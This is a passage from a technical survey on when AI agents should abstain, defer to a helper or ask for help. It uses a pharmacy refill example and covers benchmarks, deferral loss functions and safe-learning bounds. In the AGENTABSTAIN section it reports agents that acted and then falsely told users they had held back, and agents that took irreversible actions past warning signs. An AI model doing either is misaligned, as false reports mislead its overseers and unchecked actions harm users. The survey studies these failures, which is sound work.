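Standard learning algorithms start by trying everything, but Liaw and Plaut proved that if extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Their algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar input and abstains everywhere outside it. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each one until the results show that committing there does harm. The region's radius grows slowly with the planned number of rounds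 and is about 14 for a million rounds. They also proved that the average shortfall shrinks towards zero for any fixed distribution of inputs.

Caution cannot always keep losses small, however. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, every input lies 1,000 units from the familiar one, and L is 1. In one possible world, committing always earns 1. In another, it loses 999. The two worlds look identical until the agent commits. If each is equally likely, an agent that never commits gives up 500 on average, and one that tries even once loses 499.5 on average from that attempt alone. If the distance grows with the number of rounds, both figures do too, so no algorithm can make the average shortfall per round vanish. This is perceptual aliasing between whole worlds, and the agent can only tell them apart by taking the action that might be catastrophic.

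The guarantee also weakens quickly as inputs get more complex. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million rounds is about 10,000 when one number describes each input and about 316,000 when ten numbers do. The algorithm must be given L and the amount of noise in advance, and the proof assumes that abstaining is harmless.

Measuring distance from familiar inputs would not protect the refill agent's patients either, because the ambiguous record is common and falls well inside any trusted region. If the existing policy approved such records, the algorithm would keep approving them until the average result was clearly worse than abstaining, and some of those approvals would go to at-risk patients. The agent therefore needs separate checks for unfamiliar inputs and ambiguous ones.

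### Whether language models abstain

Language models don't normally apply an explicit rule like Chow's, so whether they abstain at the right times has to be tested. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this in *AbstentionBench*, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, the model must work out a dog's prednisone dose at 5 mg per kilogram without being told the dog's weight. Others rest on false premises or have no known answer. For mathematics and science, they took existing problems and deleted the background needed to solve them. A response counts as abstaining if it expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing. A small language model judged the responses and was 88% accurate on a sample that people had checked.

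The evaluation covered 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 in three sizes. Depending on the dataset, models abstained on anywhere from nearly all of the unanswerable questions, in a dataset of known unknowns, to almost none, in a set of medical questions called MediQ. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

Training for step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Abstention fell by 24% on average across only two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, each compared with the model it was built from. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. Results for o1 were mixed. In Tülu 3, another model family, abstention dropped after the training stage that rewards verifiably correct answers.

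Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that such rewards push models towards definite answers, and Chow's rule makes that plausible. If a correct answer earns a point and both errors and abstentions earn nothing, a guess can never score lower than "I don't know".

A model may detect that a problem is unanswerable and still try to answer it. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave unanswerable mathematics problems to five reasoning models from the R1-Distill and Qwen3 families. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, and by the end of the reasoning most of these could tell answerable from unanswerable problems more than 80% of the time. They then used this signal to steer the models towards abstaining. On one dataset, abstention rose from 17% to 61% in the weakest model and from 54% to 78% in the strongest, while accuracy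 on answerable problems fell by less than two points in both.

A model like this hasn't been given the dog's weight, and it doesn't act on the fact that the weight is missing. Training can't supply the weight, but training or steering can correct the second problem. Kirichenko and colleagues found that even a system prompt describing when to abstain helped noticeably.

### Agents that stop too late

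An agent that uses tools can do damage before it declines. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes agents asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory instructions. Seven models cancelled the flight before detecting the contradiction, which leaves the traveller with no flight.

Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter, a broken tool or two records that conflict. The agent should act in one and stop in the other, and it scores only if it gets both right. Always acting and always refusing both score zero, and acting at random can't beat 25%. Asking for clarification counts as stopping, so the scores cover some information-gathering as well as abstaining proper. (HiL-Bench, a separate benchmark, concentrates on escalation to a person.)

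The 17 models were GPT-4o, five versions of GPT-5, three Claude models, two Gemini models and six open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5.

| Model | Acts when it should | Stops when it should | Both tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

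The top two models are statistically tied but tend to make opposite mistakes, so which is preferable depends on how bad each mistake is. If a wrong action is twenty times as bad as a needless stop, Opus 4.7 would be the better choice. The benchmark weights the two mistakes equally.

In 74% of the failures on tasks where the problem surfaced partway through, the agent had already seen the warning sign in a tool's output and carried on. The models were no more reliable at stopping when the task would change something in the environment than when it only asked for a report. Three of them tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because there weren't enough simulated funds. In 2.6% of the runs that called for stopping, the agent took the action or delivered the result and then told the user that it had held back, so a developer who read only the final messages would have counted those runs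 as successes.

Language models wrote the tasks behind these results, although three human reviewers each judged at least 94% of a sample to be well designed. Each tested model attempted each task only once, and all 17 models predate the paper's submission in May 2026. Newer models won't necessarily be better at stopping when they should. Between generations, Claude and Gemini models gained 13 and 22 points on this, respectively, but GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got worse at it while getting better at acting.

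## Learning to defer and what the helper must know

Chow's rule takes the penalty for declining as given. When a declined case goes to a helper, that penalty depends on how well the helper handles that kind of case. In the running example, asking the pharmacist carries a fee of 2, and the pharmacist errs 5% of the time. Errors on stable patients add 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 to the average penalty, and errors on at-risk patients add 0.1 × 0.05 × 200 = 1. The average penalty for asking is therefore 3.45 per request, compared with 4 for abstaining and 9 for holding.

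A different helper could change the answer. Asking a helper who errs with probability e on either kind of patient has an expected loss of 2 + 29e, because an error on the ambiguous record carries an average penalty of 29 (90% of 10 plus 10% of 200). Asking beats abstaining when e is below about 7%, and beats holding when e is below about 24%. An agent that receives many kinds of record must make this comparison for each kind, so it needs to use past cases to learn where the helper does well.

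### Judging the agent and the helper together

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, in which a model either decides a case or passes it to a decision-maker whom the developers can't change, such as a doctor or a judge. Because the decision-maker may have facts the model lacks, but may also be biased or inconsistent, they evaluated the model by the whole system's decisions, including those the decision-maker makes.

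One example is a model that detects skin cancer and is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. If deferral depended only on the model's confidence, those cases would go to a doctor. But if the doctor misses even more of them than the model does, patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer. Similarly, passing a group's cases to a judge who is biased against that group would make the system less fair. Madras and colleagues proved that abstaining at a fixed penalty is a special case of deferring, in which the helper's loss is the same on every input.

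In the notation of the earlier sections, the system loss is

L = E[(1 − d(h)) × c(s, a(h)) + d(h) × (fee + c(s, m))]

Here d(h) is 1 if the agent defers after observation h and 0 if it decides for itself. The agent's own action is a(h), the helper's is m, and c(s, ·) is the penalty for an action in hidden state s. The value of m can depend on facts not included in h.

As with Chow's rule, each observation contributes its own share of the total, so the developers can minimise the shares one at a time. After observation h, the agent should defer when

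fee + E[c(s, m) | h] < min over a of Q(a | h)

If asking is free and all errors are equally bad, the agent should defer when the helper's chance of being right on this observation exceeds its own:

P(m is right | h) > max over a of P(a is right | h)

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved this version in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Both probabilities are conditional on h, the only information the agent has. The agent needs an estimate of how often the pharmacist is right about patients with this record, but it doesn't need the information the clinic gave the pharmacist. Developers can make that estimate from past requests if they have the pharmacist's decision and the correct decision for each one.

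### Training with a surrogate loss

The best rule is simple to write down but hard to train towards. Standard training makes small changes to a model's parameters to lower the loss. The system loss depends on who decides and what they decide, so a small change usually has no effect on it, but occasionally flips a decision and makes it jump. The loss is therefore flat almost everywhere, which gives training no direction to follow. Developers instead minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

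Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferring as one more possible answer. The model gives a score to each action and to deferring, and the usual softmax formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Write p_y for the share of the correct action y, and p_⊥ for the share of deferring. The loss on one training case is

L_CE = −ln p_y − 1[m = y] ln p_⊥

where 1[m = y] is 1 if the helper was right and 0 otherwise. When the helper was wrong, only the first term remains, and the model learns to give the correct action itself. When the helper was right, the model gets credit both for the correct action and for deferring. After training, it takes whichever option has the largest share.

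This works because the average loss over all cases with the same observation is lowest when each action's share is proportional to P(y | h) and the share for deferring is proportional to P(m = y | h). For the ambiguous record, the weights are 0.90 for approving, 0.10 for holding and 0.95 for deferring to the pharmacist. Dividing by their total of 1.95 gives shares of 46%, 5% and 49%. Deferring has the largest share exactly when the helper is more likely to be right than the best single action, so the surrogate reproduces the best rule.

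A surrogate with this property is consistent, meaning that minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the loss it replaces, whatever the distribution of cases. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. It covers only the loss the surrogate was designed to replace, which for L_CE is the error rate.

### When accuracy sends cases to the wrong place

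Suppose the usual pharmacist is away and the only available helper errs 15% of the time. The weight for deferring falls to 0.85, and the shares become 49% for approving, 5% for holding and 46% for deferring. A perfectly trained agent now approves every request, because approving is right 90% of the time and the helper is right only 85% of the time.

That choice carries a penalty of 20 per request. Asking the weaker helper carries a penalty of 2 + 29 × 0.15 = 6.35. The best way to act alone is to hold every refill, which carries a penalty of 9. Under the accuracy objective, the agent defers only if the helper's error rate is below 10%, but with the true penalties, asking is better than acting alone up to an error rate of 24%.

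An agent trained for accuracy can also defer to a helper who should not get the case. For example, a helper might judge 98% of stable patients correctly but only 30% of at-risk ones. This helper is right 91.2% of the time overall, so the agent would defer, even though the expected loss from asking would be 16.18, mostly from dangerous approvals.

The remedy is to put the penalties into the training loss. Mozannar and Sontag also give a general surrogate for this. If c(i) is the cost of option i in a training case, and c_max is the cost of the worst option in that case, the loss is

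−Σ (c_max − c(i)) ln p_i

Each option gets a weight equal to the cost it saves relative to the worst option. For a stable patient whom the weaker helper judges correctly, approving costs 0, holding costs 10 and asking costs 2, so the weights are 10, 0 and 8. The average weights over both kinds of patient and both outcomes of asking are 9.30 for approving, 20.30 for holding and 22.95 for asking. The shares at the surrogate's minimum are 17.7%, 38.6% and 43.7%, so the agent asks. (If the developers added abstaining as a fourth option, the agent would choose it, because it costs only 4.) This surrogate is also consistent, and the surrogates lead to different behaviour only because they replace different losses.

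### Models too simple for the guarantee

Real models can't represent every function, and with simpler ones it matters whether developers train the model and the deferral rule separately or together. In separate training, they train the model on all the cases, estimate how often the helper is right, and defer whenever the helper looks more reliable. Mozannar and Sontag describe a problem where this fails. The model can only draw a straight boundary between two answers. The cases come from a larger group, where no straight boundary can separate the answers, and a smaller group, where one can. The helper is perfect on the larger group. A model trained on all the cases learns a compromise boundary that doesn't separate the answers in either group. It should leave the larger group to the helper and fit the smaller one, which it learns to do only if it is trained together with the deferral rule.

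Their own surrogate trains the two together, but it has a related weakness. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) constructed data on which a linear model and a linear deferral rule could, between them, avoid every error. Neither the earlier surrogates nor the methods that compare confidence found such a pair.

The formula for L_CE suggests why. When the helper is right, the loss is −ln p_y − ln p_⊥, which is lowest when each share is one half. The model therefore pays for failing to learn the correct action even in cases it is going to defer. A flexible model can afford that. A linear model has only one boundary, and moves it to accommodate cases that the helper would have handled. Mozannar and colleagues replaced the loss with

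L_RS = −2 ln(p_y + 1[m = y] p_⊥)

When the helper is right, this loss is zero whenever the two shares add up to 1, so the model can minimize it either by learning the case or by leaving it to the helper.

The new loss is realizable-consistent, which means that if some pair in the model class makes no errors, minimising the loss over that class finds such a pair. This requires that multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant gives another model in the class, as it does for linear models and many neural networks.

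Finding the minimum can still be difficult. Mozannar and colleagues proved that, even when a perfect linear pair exists, no efficient algorithm can always find a linear pair with an error rate noticeably below 50%, unless two classes of computational problem (NP and RP) are equal, which most specialists doubt. For example, if the helper answers "no" to everything, the system answers "yes" only where the agent keeps the case and its model answers "yes", so two linear conditions must hold at once. Learning two such conditions from examples is already known to be hard. Without a helper, there is only one condition to learn, and standard methods find it quickly.

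In simulations, ordinary training with L_RS reached almost zero error when a perfect pair existed. In a noisier version with 1,000 training cases, where the best possible error rate was 7.5%, L_RS reached 17.8% and the best earlier method 21.4%. An exact search reached 11.2%, but it is too slow for large datasets. With a small neural network that classified photographs, L_RS beat the next-best method by only 0.8% on average, so it seems to matter most for simple models. Training with L_RS can also make the model very poor at the cases it defers, which is a problem if the helper is ever unavailable.

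Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether L_RS was also consistent in the original sense, which covers flexible models and data on which some errors are unavoidable. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved that it is. They also found a broader family of losses, some of which keep both guarantees when the cost of deferring includes an asking fee. Their set-up counts every mistake by the model itself as 1, so the losses need further weighting for an agent whose own mistakes count as 10 or 200.

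### Several helpers, and what to tell them

With several helpers, the best rule is to compare the expected cost of asking each one, including the fee, with the expected cost of acting alone, and choose the lowest. Suppose a doctor with access to the full medical record charges 3 and errs 1% of the time. On the ambiguous record, asking the doctor costs 3 + 0.29 = 3.29, slightly less than the pharmacist's 3.45. If the doctor's fee were 4, the pharmacist would be the better choice.

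Earlier surrogate losses for several helpers were consistent but had the weakness that Mozannar and colleagues found in the single-helper case. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) designed losses without this weakness. With two or more helpers, the logarithm used in L_RS no longer meets the conditions of their proof, but other functions do. They also cover a two-stage version, in which the model already exists and developers train only the rule that assigns cases. This suits an agent already in use because its own decisions don't change. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) calls their consistency analysis the most general so far for learning to defer.

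An agent can also choose what information to send with a case. Suppose it can fetch a laboratory result for a fee of 1, and any helper who has the result errs 2% of the time. The weaker helper errs 15% of the time without the result, so fetching it saves 29 × 0.13 = 3.77, and the agent should fetch it. The pharmacist errs 5% of the time without it, so fetching it saves 29 × 0.03 = 0.87, which is less than the fee.

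Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) study this joint choice in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*. The best policy finds the advice that gives each helper the lowest total penalty, counting "no advice" as an option with no added penalty, and then picks the helper with the lowest total. They proved that a natural training method, which multiplies a loss for the choice of helper by a loss for the choice of advice, can learn the wrong policy. Suppose the first helper has a penalty of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The agent should use the first helper without advice. But in one version of the method, a helper's score is twice the square root of the product of its two penalties, which is 0.60 for the first helper and 0.40 for the second. The agent picks the second helper because the first helper's score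 includes the high penalty for advice the agent would not have used.

Their own method estimates the error rate of every combination, then adds the known fees. It had the lowest average cost in two sets of tests, one on fact-checking and one on fraud detection, but the margins were small. At one fee level in the fact-checking task, its average cost was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for the standard method. Both sets of tests used models as helpers, so the results don't show how well people would use the advice.

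### Using an answer without obeying it

When an agent defers, one party decides without using what the other knows. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, show how much accuracy this can lose. In their example, two yes-or-no facts determine which of four equally common answers is correct. The machine knows one fact, perhaps from a patient's vital signs, and the doctor knows the other, perhaps from a conversation. Each can only narrow the answer down to two possibilities, so the system is right half the time, no matter which cases the machine defers. If the doctor instead reports the missing fact and the machine combines it with its own, the system is always right.

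The correct decision on a refill might depend on both the exact dose, which the agent knows, and the kidney result, which the clinic knows. The agent should then ask for the result and decide for itself, which counts as gathering information rather than deferring. Pugnana and colleagues proved that if the helper's time is limited, the agent should ask about the cases where an answer would reduce its expected loss the most, up to the limit.

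Even an inaccurate answer can be worth its fee if its errors are predictable. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes in temperature but always forecasts too high. Its raw forecasts may not be worth buying, but they may be the best available once the agent subtracts the usual excess.

An agent that is still learning how to correct a helper's answers can stop asking too soon. Its first corrected answers are poor, which makes the helper look unhelpful, so the agent stops asking and never gets the data it needs to improve the correction. Montreuil and colleagues' algorithm estimates how much of the loss could come from the unfinished correction, and keeps asking while the helper might still prove worthwhile. Under their assumptions, its average shortfall against the best available choice shrinks towards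 zero. On four streams of test data, it had a lower total loss, including fees, than seven methods that use the helper's answers unchanged. However, the algorithm receives the true outcome after every round, whether or not it asked. A refill agent would often never learn whether a patient it had turned away was stable.

### Can the helper tell the patients apart?

A helper can be right most of the time without knowing anything about the individual patient. On the ambiguous record, someone who always answers "stable" is right 90% of the time. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, devised a test that distinguishes knowledge about the patient from high average accuracy.

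They begin with a thought experiment. If two patients have identical X-rays and a doctor can tell which of them has a collapsed lung, the doctor must have information that the X-rays don't contain. Since identical X-rays hardly ever occur, they look instead for groups of cases that a chosen class of models can't separate. Let Y be the true outcome, here 1 for an at-risk patient and 0 for a stable one, and let f(h) be a model's prediction. A set S of observations is α-indistinguishable if, within S,

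|Cov(f(h), Y)| ≤ α for every model f in the class

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and is zero when they are unrelated. The patients who share the ambiguous record form such a set with α = 0 for any class of models, because every model has to give them all the same prediction.

The test then computes the covariance between Y and the helper's judgement Ŷ within the set. Of the patients with the ambiguous record, 10% are at-risk, and the pharmacist answers "at-risk" for 14%. If the answers were unrelated to who is at-risk, the two would coincide for 0.10 × 0.14 = 1.4% of these patients. They actually coincide for 9.5%, so the covariance is 0.095 − 0.014 = 0.081. With 100 past requests, an uninformed helper's covariance would usually fall within about 0.02 of zero, so 0.081 would stand out.

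The table compares this with other helpers, all with a fee of 2. The last column assumes the agent does whatever the helper decides.

| Helper | How often right | Covariance | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs 5% of the time | 95% | 0.081 | 3.45 |
| Errs 15% of the time | 85% | 0.063 | 6.35 |
| Always answers "stable" | 90% | 0 | 22 |
| Answers "at-risk" for a random 10% | 82% | 0 | 20.9 |
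| Always holds the refill | 10% | 0 | 11 |
| Errs 95% of the time | 5% | −0.081 | 29.55 |

Of the two helpers, only the less accurate one, who is right 85% of the time rather than 90%, knows anything about individual patients.

### What a nonzero covariance is worth

Alur and colleagues' main theorem turns the covariance into a guaranteed improvement. Within an α-indistinguishable set, take the straight-line formula that best predicts Y from Ŷ. Then, for every model f in the class,

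E[(Y − prediction from Ŷ)²] + 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ E[(Y − f(h))²] + 2α

If α is small, the helper's judgement alone predicts better than any model in the class, with a squared error that is lower by at least four times the squared covariance, minus 2α.

The 4 comes from a limit on how much the helper's judgements can vary. Predicting the average of Y for everyone gives a squared error equal to the variance of Y. Linear regression on Ŷ lowers this error by Cov(Y, Ŷ)² / Var(Ŷ). The judgements lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most 1/4, which it reaches when half are 0 and half are 1. The reduction is therefore at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)². The term 2α allows for models that predict Y slightly better than its average does within the set.

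For the ambiguous record, no model can get its squared error below 0.09. The theorem guarantees that the pharmacist's answers lower this error by at least 4 × 0.081² = 0.026. The true reduction is 0.054, about twice as much, because the answers have a variance of 0.12, roughly half the maximum. If the set were only 0.02-indistinguishable, 2α would be 0.04 and the theorem would guarantee no reduction.

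Since the formula squares the covariance, the helper who errs 95% of the time is as informative as the one who errs 5% of the time. An agent that obeyed this helper would pay 29.55 per request, and one that did the opposite would pay 3.45. (Such a helper might have misread which box on a form means "approve".)

A second theorem covers models that give only yes-or-no predictions. If the absolute value of the covariance exceeds √(α/2), no model in the class can account for everything the helper's judgement reveals about the outcome. With α at 0.01, the threshold is 0.071, and the pharmacist's covariance exceeds it. The result applies only to the chosen class, though. The helper might know a fact that the observation leaves out, or might just make better use of the observation than those models do. In the second case, a better model could replace the helper.

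### X-rays that eight models could not separate

Alur and colleagues tried the method on chest X-rays, where the main task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. They used eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition, all trained on 224,316 images, and a separate set of 500 images that eight radiologists had examined. The majority view of five radiologists served as the correct answer, and the other three radiologists were the helpers.

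Over all 500 images, the radiologists and the models did about equally well. Alur and colleagues then separated out the 148 images (29.6%) for which all eight models gave a positive answer. Within this set, the models couldn't tell patients apart, but the radiologists could to some extent.

The published rates correspond to 106 patients in the set with atelectasis and 42 without, which gives the following counts:

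| Who decides | Patients without atelectasis correctly cleared (of 42) | Patients with atelectasis missed (of 106) |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight models | 0 | 0 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 |

All three radiologists had a positive covariance with the correct answer, so their judgements contained information that the models' predictions did not. The first and third radiologists would each have made one fewer mistake than the models, and the second would have made nine more. But if missing atelectasis (a collapsed lung) is worse than a false alarm, the agent should not defer to any of them on this set. It could still use their answers as evidence. When the first radiologist answered "no", the chance of atelectasis fell from 72% to 49%.

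The radiologists had only the X-ray, as the models did, so they were reading something in the images that these eight models had missed. Better models might learn to read it too. Alur and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound on what radiologists can add, since in a hospital radiologists could also examine the patient. But the comparison may overstate the radiologists' skill, because other radiologists supplied the correct answers, and any habits the profession shares would count as skill. Results were similar for two other conditions, and the sample was too small to tell for the remaining two.

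In a second study, the people did have more to look at than the algorithms. They saw photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. The algorithms had a list of 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. Alur and colleagues built their own predictor by combining simple decision trees. It was right 72.2% of the time, against 67.3% for the best group of human guessers. But when Alur and colleagues sorted the photographs into three sets by its predictions, people's guesses still tracked the outcome within each set, so people had information that the predictor lacked even though they were less accurate.

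### Why people stay useful after the agent has learned

Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, argue that when a person and an agent perceive different things, the agent still needs the person after it has learned the task. They disagree with developers who see people mainly as teachers, whom an agent can do without once it has learned.

In their simulated example, a physician sees the same patient repeatedly and decides each time whether to give a drug. The physician knows the patient's corticosteroid level, mood and financial situation, all of which affect health. For privacy reasons, the agent sees only the corticosteroid level. The agent is given the exact probability of every outcome, so it has nothing left to learn about the task in general, but it still does no better than choosing at random.

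The physician does worse than random, so an agent that learned by copying the physician or deferred to them would do badly. The agent that did best asks what the physician intends to do, treats the answer as an extra observation and then chooses for itself. The physician's choice depends on the patient's mood and finances, so it reveals something about them even when it is wrong. The physician is like the helper in the table who errs 95% of the time, but in a problem with many steps.

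Zhang and Bareinboim proved that an agent that receives the person's intended action, and makes the best use of it, never does worse than one that ignores it. They also proved that the agent does no better if the person acts only on what the agent can also observe.

The physician's poor performance comes from the paper's choice of numbers and is not evidence about real doctors. The result that advice never hurts also leaves out the asking fee, although another part of the paper limits how much advice the agent can use. The agent also has to know how the person's choices relate to the hidden facts, which it could learn from past cases in which it asked, acted and saw the result. It would still need a new answer for each patient, because one patient's mood doesn't predict the next one's.

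### A helper with the same record

If the pharmacist can't reach the clinic and has to decide from the pharmacy record, the pharmacist's answers have no covariance with the patients' true state. The pharmacist can then do no better than hold every refill, as the agent does. With the fee, the average penalty is 11.

Developers could easily overlook this. The agent's log would show that a qualified person had reviewed each request, and the pharmacist might agree with the agent every time, which would look reassuring. Even a pharmacist who approved nine in ten requests at random would seem to be exercising judgement. A phone line to the clinic would help the pharmacist, but more training wouldn't, for the same reason that it doesn't help the agent.

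A second reader of the same record can still help an agent that reads it badly. At the clinic where at-risk patients' records always list a kidney drug that the agent overlooks, a pharmacist would notice the drug, and the covariance would be as high as 0.09. In that case, though, the agent could update its policy instead of asking.

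## Asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

The methods in the last section use past cases with known outcomes to learn when to defer. An agent without such cases has to learn while it works, and one of its mistakes could kill a patient. Several papers prove that an agent can learn safely in these conditions if it can ask a helper, and that it will need to ask less and less often. Both results require the helper and the agent to see the same things.

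### Why trial and error fails

Learning theorists usually want an agent's average regret, the reward it loses per round compared with a better policy, to shrink towards zero. The standard method is to try every action. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent tries each of two actions 50 times before settling on the better one. The agent loses at most 50 units of reward during these trials, which is 5% of the maximum reward over 1,000 rounds and 0.005% over a million.

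Trial and error works only if the agent can go back after a bad trial. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a world where action A earns 1 every time, while action B moves the agent to a state where it can never earn anything again. In a second world, A and B are swapped. The two worlds look identical until the agent acts. If they are equally likely, any first action leads into the trap half the time, and the average regret is about 500 over 1,000 rounds and about 500,000 over a million, so the average regret per round never falls.

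Most guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that the agent starts over after each attempt. Others change the definition of regret, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. These guarantees compare the agent with a better policy only in the states the agent reaches. By that measure, an agent stuck in the trap is doing as well as possible, since every action there earns nothing.

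According to Kosoy, algorithms with such guarantees for broad classes of problems end up entering every trap they encounter. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a similar result that, in general environments, an agent sure to learn the best policy in the long run must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, even those that destroy it.

A helper who knows which world the agent is in can solve the two-action problem with one answer, but it is harder for the agent to know when to ask.

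### Multiplying the chances of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. In each round, the agent receives an observation and either acts or asks the helper (called a "mentor" in the paper). The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The agent never sees these probabilities, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened. It learns only from the helper's answers.

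Suppose that a wrong approval by the refill agent has a 1% chance of killing the patient and a wrong hold has a 0.05% chance. These figures apply only to this section and keep the 20-to-1 ratio of the penalties.

| Who decides requests with the ambiguous record | Chance of a death per request | Chance of no deaths in 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, approving everything | 0.1% | 37% |
| The agent, holding everything | 0.045% | 64% |
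| The pharmacist | 0.007% | 93% |

Regret is the helper's chance of getting through all T rounds minus the agent's:

R = Π μ_t(x_t, m(x_t)) − Π μ_t(x_t, y_t)

Here x_t is the observation in round t, y_t is the agent's action, m(x_t) is the helper's action, and μ_t gives the payoff. An agent that holds everything has a regret of 0.93 − 0.64 = 0.29.

Plaut and colleagues aim for both total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. The regret target is much stricter than the usual one, which concerns only average regret. A 0.1% risk of catastrophe per round makes catastrophe almost certain over 10,000 rounds, even though the average shortfall may look small. The agent meets the regret target by adjusting its settings to the planned number of rounds, so it needs to be more cautious from the start of a longer job.

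The guarantee also depends on how safe the helper is. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no available helper is almost always safe, it may be better not to use an agent for the job.

### When asking rarely is not enough

To ask less often, the agent must apply the helper's answer for one observation to others. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

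If the agent faces x but takes the action the helper would take for x′, its payoff changes by at most L times the distance between the two observations.

Even with this assumption, they proved that in the worst case an agent must either keep asking or face almost certain catastrophe. The proof divides the observations, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't use an answer from one section to learn which action is safe in another.

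For example, with a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, at least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the agent has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of 0.0025%, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the helper would certainly have avoided it.

The helper's policy in this proof becomes more complicated as the number of rounds grows. The positive result avoids this by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of observations for which the class contains a rule for every possible assignment of two actions. Rules of the form "hold if the dose is above some limit" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule holds a lower dose and approves a higher one. If the class has a finite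 VC dimension, the result also requires that the observations not be too concentrated in small regions. It doesn't need that condition if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement.

### The algorithm

Before it starts, the agent reduces the class to a finite list of candidate policies and gives each the same weight. In every round, it then does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the helper whatever the observation is. It takes the helper's action and lowers the weight of every candidate that disagreed.
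2. Otherwise, it picks a candidate at random, in proportion to the weights, and notes the action that candidate proposes.
3. It finds the nearest stored observation for which the helper chose that same action.
4. If there is none within a set distance, it asks the helper, takes the helper's action and stores the observation with the answer.
5. If there is one, it takes the proposed action.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how bad each one can be. The agent acts alone only when the helper has already chosen the same action for a nearby observation, so by local generalization, a mistake adds a risk of at most L times the distance limit.

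Plaut and colleagues proved that this algorithm meets both targets, but progress can be slow. If one number describes each observation, the bounds over a million rounds are about 100,000 questions and a regret of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten numbers, they are about 720,000 questions and a regret of 0.52, which guarantees very little.

### From single decisions to sequences

This set-up scores the agent and the helper on the same observations, so it doesn't count the harm when the agent steers itself into a worse situation. It also ignores every benefit except survival. Plaut and colleagues (2025) removed both limits. In their version, the agent and the helper start from the same place and act separately, and regret is the difference in their total rewards. If the agent falls into a trap that the helper avoids, every later round adds to its regret.

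They reach a guarantee for this problem in three steps, called reductions, each of which builds on a solution to an easier problem.

- Start with an algorithm that learns the correct action after every round, in a setting where no mistake is final. Let it learn only from a random sample of rounds in which the agent asks. If the agent asks in a tenth of the rounds, the bound on its mistakes grows by at most a factor of ten.
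- Follow that algorithm in familiar states and ask the helper in unfamiliar ones. This is the distance check again, but it now works with any suitable algorithm.
- Use the same algorithm to earn rewards, with no further changes. The agent can lose reward by reaching worse states than the helper would have, or by choosing worse actions in the states it reaches. An algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe limits both kinds of loss.

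The last step assumes that local generalization also applies to transitions between states. In a given state, the helper's action for a similar state must lead to nearly the same range of next states as the helper's action for the state itself. If the algorithm's total shortfall in avoiding catastrophe is at most R for any payoffs that satisfy local generalization, its regret in reward is at most (T + 1) × R. When R is 0.01 and T is a million, this bound is about 10,000, or 0.01 per round.

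Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for problems with irreversible mistakes and infinitely many states. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of distance between states, and the share of rounds in which it asks for help falls very slowly when each state takes many numbers to describe.

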